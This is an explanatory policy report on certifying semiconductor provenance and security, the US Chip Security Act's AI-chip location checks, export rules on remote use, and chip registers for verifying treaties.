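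## Could provenance laws be extended to certify trusted chips?

Provenance laws could support a certificate of who made a chip and who has handled it, but they offer little help in judging whether its circuits are safe. No government or trade body appears to have proposed turning a forced-labour law into a chip security certificate, though several have proposed parts of such a system. Congress may soon require checks on where AI chips go after export.

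### What governments and companies have proposed

The closest thing to a certificate scheme comes from the chip industry. SEMI has started "Phase 0" of a traceability initiative. Semiconductor Engineering describes it as an attempt to agree on compatible identifiers for chips and companies worldwide and to link their records through digital certificates. Other industry groups have worked out how independent certificate authorities could vouch for a chip's identifier, but few companies use their schemes. SEMI must first settle what traceability is for, so a certificate that buyers could ask for is still a long way off.

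Even a server full of genuine chips can run malicious firmware. Daniel DiMase, who runs the company Aerocyonics, was therefore too optimistic when he told the same publication that once a chip can prove its origin, "every subsequent system gains that trust by inheritance".

Government proposals mostly concern suppliers. The US Commerce Department is considering a register of organisations that certify they use no covered semiconductors, and the EU's proposed security of supply declaration would outline who supplies the chips in a product. In the US-led Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, Japan, South Korea and other governments promised to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI but did not create a certificate.

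The Chip Security Act, a US bill against AI chip smuggling, comes closer to combining provenance and security. The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lists "traceability and provenance of materials and data across the product lifecycle" among the practices that Commerce could help to develop. But the bill includes provenance only as a research topic, and the duty the bill would create concerns a chip's location.

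### Which legal tools would work for security

The presumption of forced labour for Xinjiang works because importers can rebut it with records showing, for example, that they bought their aluminium elsewhere. An importer could likewise rebut a presumption that a certain company's chips contain hidden functions by showing that another company made the chips. If the suspect company did make them, the importer would have to prove that billions of transistors contain nothing harmful, which no laboratory can do. The presumption would then amount to a ban on that company's chips, which Section 5949 already achieves more directly.

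Audits at narrow points in the supply chain could be adapted to chips more easily. Only a few foundries make advanced chips, so auditing them would be practical, as it is with smelters. Confirming that a foundry's masks matched the approved design would cover every wafer printed from them. But a malicious function can also already be in the design when it reaches the foundry, and there are far more chip designers and sellers of ready-made circuits than foundries. AI processors are an easier case because a few designers account for most sales.

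A supplier's certificate is useful evidence of a chip's origin because the supplier knows whom it paid, but the supplier may not know whether the chip is secure. For 14 years, Infineon could have certified in good faith, but wrongly, that its security chips would resist attack. Protecting companies from liability for honest mistakes is reasonable when they certify who made a chip. Extending that protection to security claims would also shield companies that had never tested anything, so protection for those claims should depend on an outside evaluation.

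A public register has a similar problem. Unlike an entry about who made a chip, which stays true, an entry about its security can become false overnight when a researcher publishes a new attack. A security register would need separate, dated entries for each version of a chip and a quick way to withdraw them.

Customs officers can hold a server until the importer produces its records, and solar companies built their tracing systems under that kind of pressure. With the right equipment, officers could also check a chip's identity, but they could not search it for hidden circuits at a port. Import controls also do not stop smugglers from taking AI chips out of the country.

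### One certificate, from design to data centre

Suppose a company in California designs an AI processor. A foundry in Taiwan makes the dies, and an OSAT there combines two of them with memory from South Korea. The factory in Mexico builds the server, and an operator in Malaysia installs it. The following design combines parts of existing proposals, though nobody has proposed it as a whole:

| Step | Who signs, and for what | Independent check | Who is liable if it is false |
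|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Designer, for the final layout and a list of bought-in circuits | A laboratory reviews the design code | Designer |
| Fabrication | Foundry, for masks that match the layout, and for the wafer numbers | An auditor checks the mask data; a laboratory opens a few dies from each set of masks | Foundry |
| Packaging | OSAT, for the dies and memory in each package | An auditor compares dies received with packages shipped | OSAT |
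| Certification | Certificate authority, for the evidence so far and the processor's digital key | An accreditation body inspects the authority | Authority, if it was careless |
| Server | Factory, for which processors are in which server | The buyer's equipment checks each processor's key | Factory |
| Data centre | Operator, for receipt and installation | An inspector checks a sample on site | Operator |

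The designer would sign a hash of the layout file so that the auditor could confirm that the foundry had used the right file without the designer having to publish it. The authority would issue certificates only after final testing, and no more than the foundry's output allows. If the foundry reports 20,000 good dies and each processor needs two, the limit is 10,000 certificates.

Each company would be liable for its own statements and could rely in good faith on those of others. Otherwise the factory in Mexico would have to guarantee a design review it could not check.

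The certificate should list its findings separately instead of calling the processor "trusted". A buyer might learn that a named foundry made the dies, that the sampled dies matched the layout, and that a laboratory failed to extract the key in tests on a certain date. A claim about forced labour would need its own entry and further evidence, because the table omits earlier stages such as the quartz mine and the smelter.

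The authority would also need to revoke certificates at different scales. A design flaw would affect all 10,000 processors. If a thief stole the OSAT's signing key, the authority would have to revoke every certificate that might depend on a forged packaging record. If one processor disappeared from a lorry, the authority would revoke only that processor's certificate. The operator's equipment would check the revocation list when a server arrived and at intervals afterwards, and a data centre without an internet connection would need regular copies of the list.

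Revocation should only warn the owner, who could then decide whether to install a fix, replace the processor or move it to less sensitive work. If revocation also disabled the processor, anyone who gained control of the authority's systems could shut down thousands of servers.

### A label, a purchasing rule or an import rule

Governments could leave such a certificate voluntary, require it for their own purchases or require it for imports:

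| | Voluntary label | Procurement condition | Import condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Companies whose customers ask for it | Suppliers to public agencies | Everyone who imports the chip |
| Effect of having no certificate | Some customers may go elsewhere | Agencies cannot buy the product | Nobody can import the product |
| Main weakness | Doubtful makers can ignore it | Private buyers get no direct protection | Delays in certification could cause shortages |

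A voluntary label might spread among makers of AI processors. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that defence buyers, car makers and large data-centre operators are willing to pay for trusted devices. The data-centre operators hope traceability will help them find processors that miscalculate without warning. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne said a previous employer had resisted giving customers a readable identifier until a system maker further down the supply chain made it a condition of sale.

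Harrison's company sells tools for this work, so it may overestimate demand. Few buyers would pay extra for a certified version of a 50-cent part.

A procurement condition looks like the best starting point, because an agency can limit it to important systems and grant waivers when no certified product exists. Suppliers that have obtained a certificate for one agency could then show it to private customers. An import condition would affect many more companies at once, before anyone knew whether laboratories could meet the demand.

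Easier exports would be another incentive. Under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, Commerce would assess whether processors with approved security mechanisms could be exported to more countries.

### The Chip Security Act in early December 2026

If the operator in Malaysia sold its server to a company in Shenzhen, the record of how its processor was made would still be true. Such a record does not cover what happens after manufacture, so somebody has to keep checking where the processor is.

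Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes market vendors in Shenzhen openly selling Nvidia's H100, a processor that US rules keep from Chinese buyers. It disputes a past statement by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

Congress has been working on the problem since May 2025, and its bill, the *Chip Security Act*, has become looser over time. Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the original text in the House (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares that text with the version a House committee passed in March 2026. Huizenga offered a further version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

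| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What it requires | Location verification | A mechanism that can reveal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same kind of mechanism, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Reports of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Required by a rule due within a year | Optional for Commerce |

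The June version covers processors for AI data centres when a company exports them or moves them within a foreign country. Commerce could choose among several kinds of check and vary them by region and company:

- inspections or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the processors;
- regular statements from a US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all of them;
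- electronic location checks;
- other methods that give significant confidence.

It would not apply to processors inside the United States or to foundries that don't also design the processors. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

On 3 December 2026, the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) attributes the bills' progress to bipartisan criticism of Nvidia's leadership over its compliance with export controls.

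The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the text takes language from the Chip Security Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe new duties for businesses to track their chips and say that the House could vote within days. The bill is not yet law, and negotiators may have changed the details of the June version. If Congress kept that version's one-year deadline, the basic requirement would start around the end of 2027.

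### How an electronic location check works

A server at a known location checks the processor's private key with a random number, as a buyer would to confirm a chip's identity, and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in km ≈ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

Suppose the known server is in Singapore and the processor is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the processor is at most 500 kilometres from Singapore. The nearest point in mainland China, on the coast of Hainan island, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds by fibre, or about 13 by a faster radio link.

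The owner can make the processor seem further away by delaying a reply, but can make it seem closer only if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device near the server. The method therefore depends on how well the processor protects its key.

The check is harder to interpret near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a reply that took 2 milliseconds could have come from either side of the border. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, and a processor that never replies could be broken, in storage or in China. If 1 per cent of 100,000 exported processors failed to reply at any given time, there would be 1,000 cases to investigate.

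*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says developers have already demonstrated checks of this kind on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

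In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's processors are in. This only partly answers the association, because a tool that honest customers choose to use is easier to build than one that smugglers cannot defeat. Foster wants to go further in 2027, with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and a check of that licence before the processor could connect.

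### Why location does not show use

A processor can stay in Malaysia while a customer in China uses it over the internet. The US export rule of November 2026 covers such remote use. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

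An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. The Malaysian operator would cross it by increasing the number it rents to a Chinese company from 700 to 800. Location checks would not detect this, because no processor would move. Somebody would have to check the operator's customer records and find out who owns the customers.

The rule also applies when the holder of the processors later changes how it uses them, even if the holder took no part in the original sale. A factory certificate could help investigators identify the processors but could not show who was using them.

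### What a register of AI chips could add

The June version of the Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported processor's location and current user, and to demand the information needed from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the processor. Factory certificates would give that record a reliable starting list. If investigators found a processor in Shenzhen, they could start with its last recorded user.

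Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify international treaties. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the text supports the point that Commerce could decide not to keep a record.

Under an agreement that limited AI computing, inspectors could use the register to work out how many processors they should be able to find. Suppose makers had registered a million processors. If governments declared 930,000 in data centres and proved that they had destroyed 40,000, then 30,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for a substantial secret data centre. Inspectors would need other methods to locate the missing processors and to learn what the declared ones were computing.

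The June version would be a poor basis for such an agreement because it omits processors inside the United States and has no access to China's records of its own chip production. Each side would have to register its domestic chips and let the other check the totals.

Rehman also criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections, since an operator that knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. This matters most when inspectors are looking for secret processors. When they are looking for missing ones, the operator has to produce them, and their digital keys would prevent it from substituting others. If an operator had diverted 200 of its 10,000 processors, checking 150 at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one missing processor:

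1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Unlike a laboratory search for hidden circuits, this check does not destroy anything, so inspectors could test far more of them.

### Costs, secrets and false certificates

Small companies would pay more for each certified chip. If certifying a design and its production cost $1 million, a company that sold 10,000 processors for $30,000 each would pay $100 per processor, or about 0.3 per cent of the price. A start-up that sold 500 at the same price would pay $2,000 per processor, or nearly 7 per cent. Certifying a million power-control chips that sell for 50 cents each would cost twice as much as the chips. Governments could reduce the burden by subsidising small designers, accepting earlier reviews of circuits they buy from other firms, and exempting simple parts.

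Trade secrets are a harder problem, as the companies at NIST's January workshop made clear. In the design above, the auditor would see the mask data and supplier records, and the buyer would see only the signed results. Companies would still have to trust the auditor, and an auditor that worked for several competitors would be an attractive target for spies.

Some companies would sign false statements. If a false certificate earned a supplier $200,000 and the supplier had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, a fine of less than $2 million would leave the fraud profitable on average. Random inspections would help as much as higher fines, because if they doubled the chance of detection, a $1 million fine would have the same effect as a $2 million fine without them.

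Location checks could also introduce new security weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises this objection to the original bill, which required location verification on every covered chip. The June version gives Commerce alternatives, such as inspections, and does not direct it to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a processor's cybersecurity. An electronic check would still need software that answers external messages, and an outside laboratory should try to attack that software before it becomes compulsory.

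### When governments trust different suppliers

A certificate could also become a form of protectionism. If only American laboratories could issue it, foreign chip makers might have to wait longer or reveal more than their American competitors. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid such discrimination, and under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, product rules should not restrict trade more than necessary. Governments can invoke an exception for essential security interests, though they disagree about how far a trade panel may question its use.

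Governments have more freedom in public purchasing, because the main obligations apply only to those that have joined a separate procurement agreement, which China has long been negotiating to join. That freedom is another reason to begin with a procurement condition, preferably one that accepts tests from qualified foreign laboratories.

The United States already links trade to other countries' treatment of its chips. In the November export rule, BIS says it will consider import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. In July 2026 China denounced the plan to add export measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

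The two governments also disagree about what makes a chip trustworthy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI processor Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed to American calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no technical evidence that the H20 contained any. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and later also denied that they had kill switches or spyware.

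The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids such functions. The bill's June text is weaker: nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would restrict a processor to certain places. The text does not stop a company from adding either one voluntarily. A Chinese buyer would therefore need evidence about the processor itself, which neither the act nor a record of manufacture would provide.

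An evaluation by a laboratory that both the American and Chinese governments accepted would help, although it could not rule out every hidden function. Governments in the Common Criteria arrangement already recognise each other's certificates at the lower levels of assurance, but China is not a member. Even without mutual recognition, both governments could use the facts in a certificate. An American agency might buy a processor because its certificate named an American designer and included a location check, and a Chinese ministry might reject it for the same reasons.
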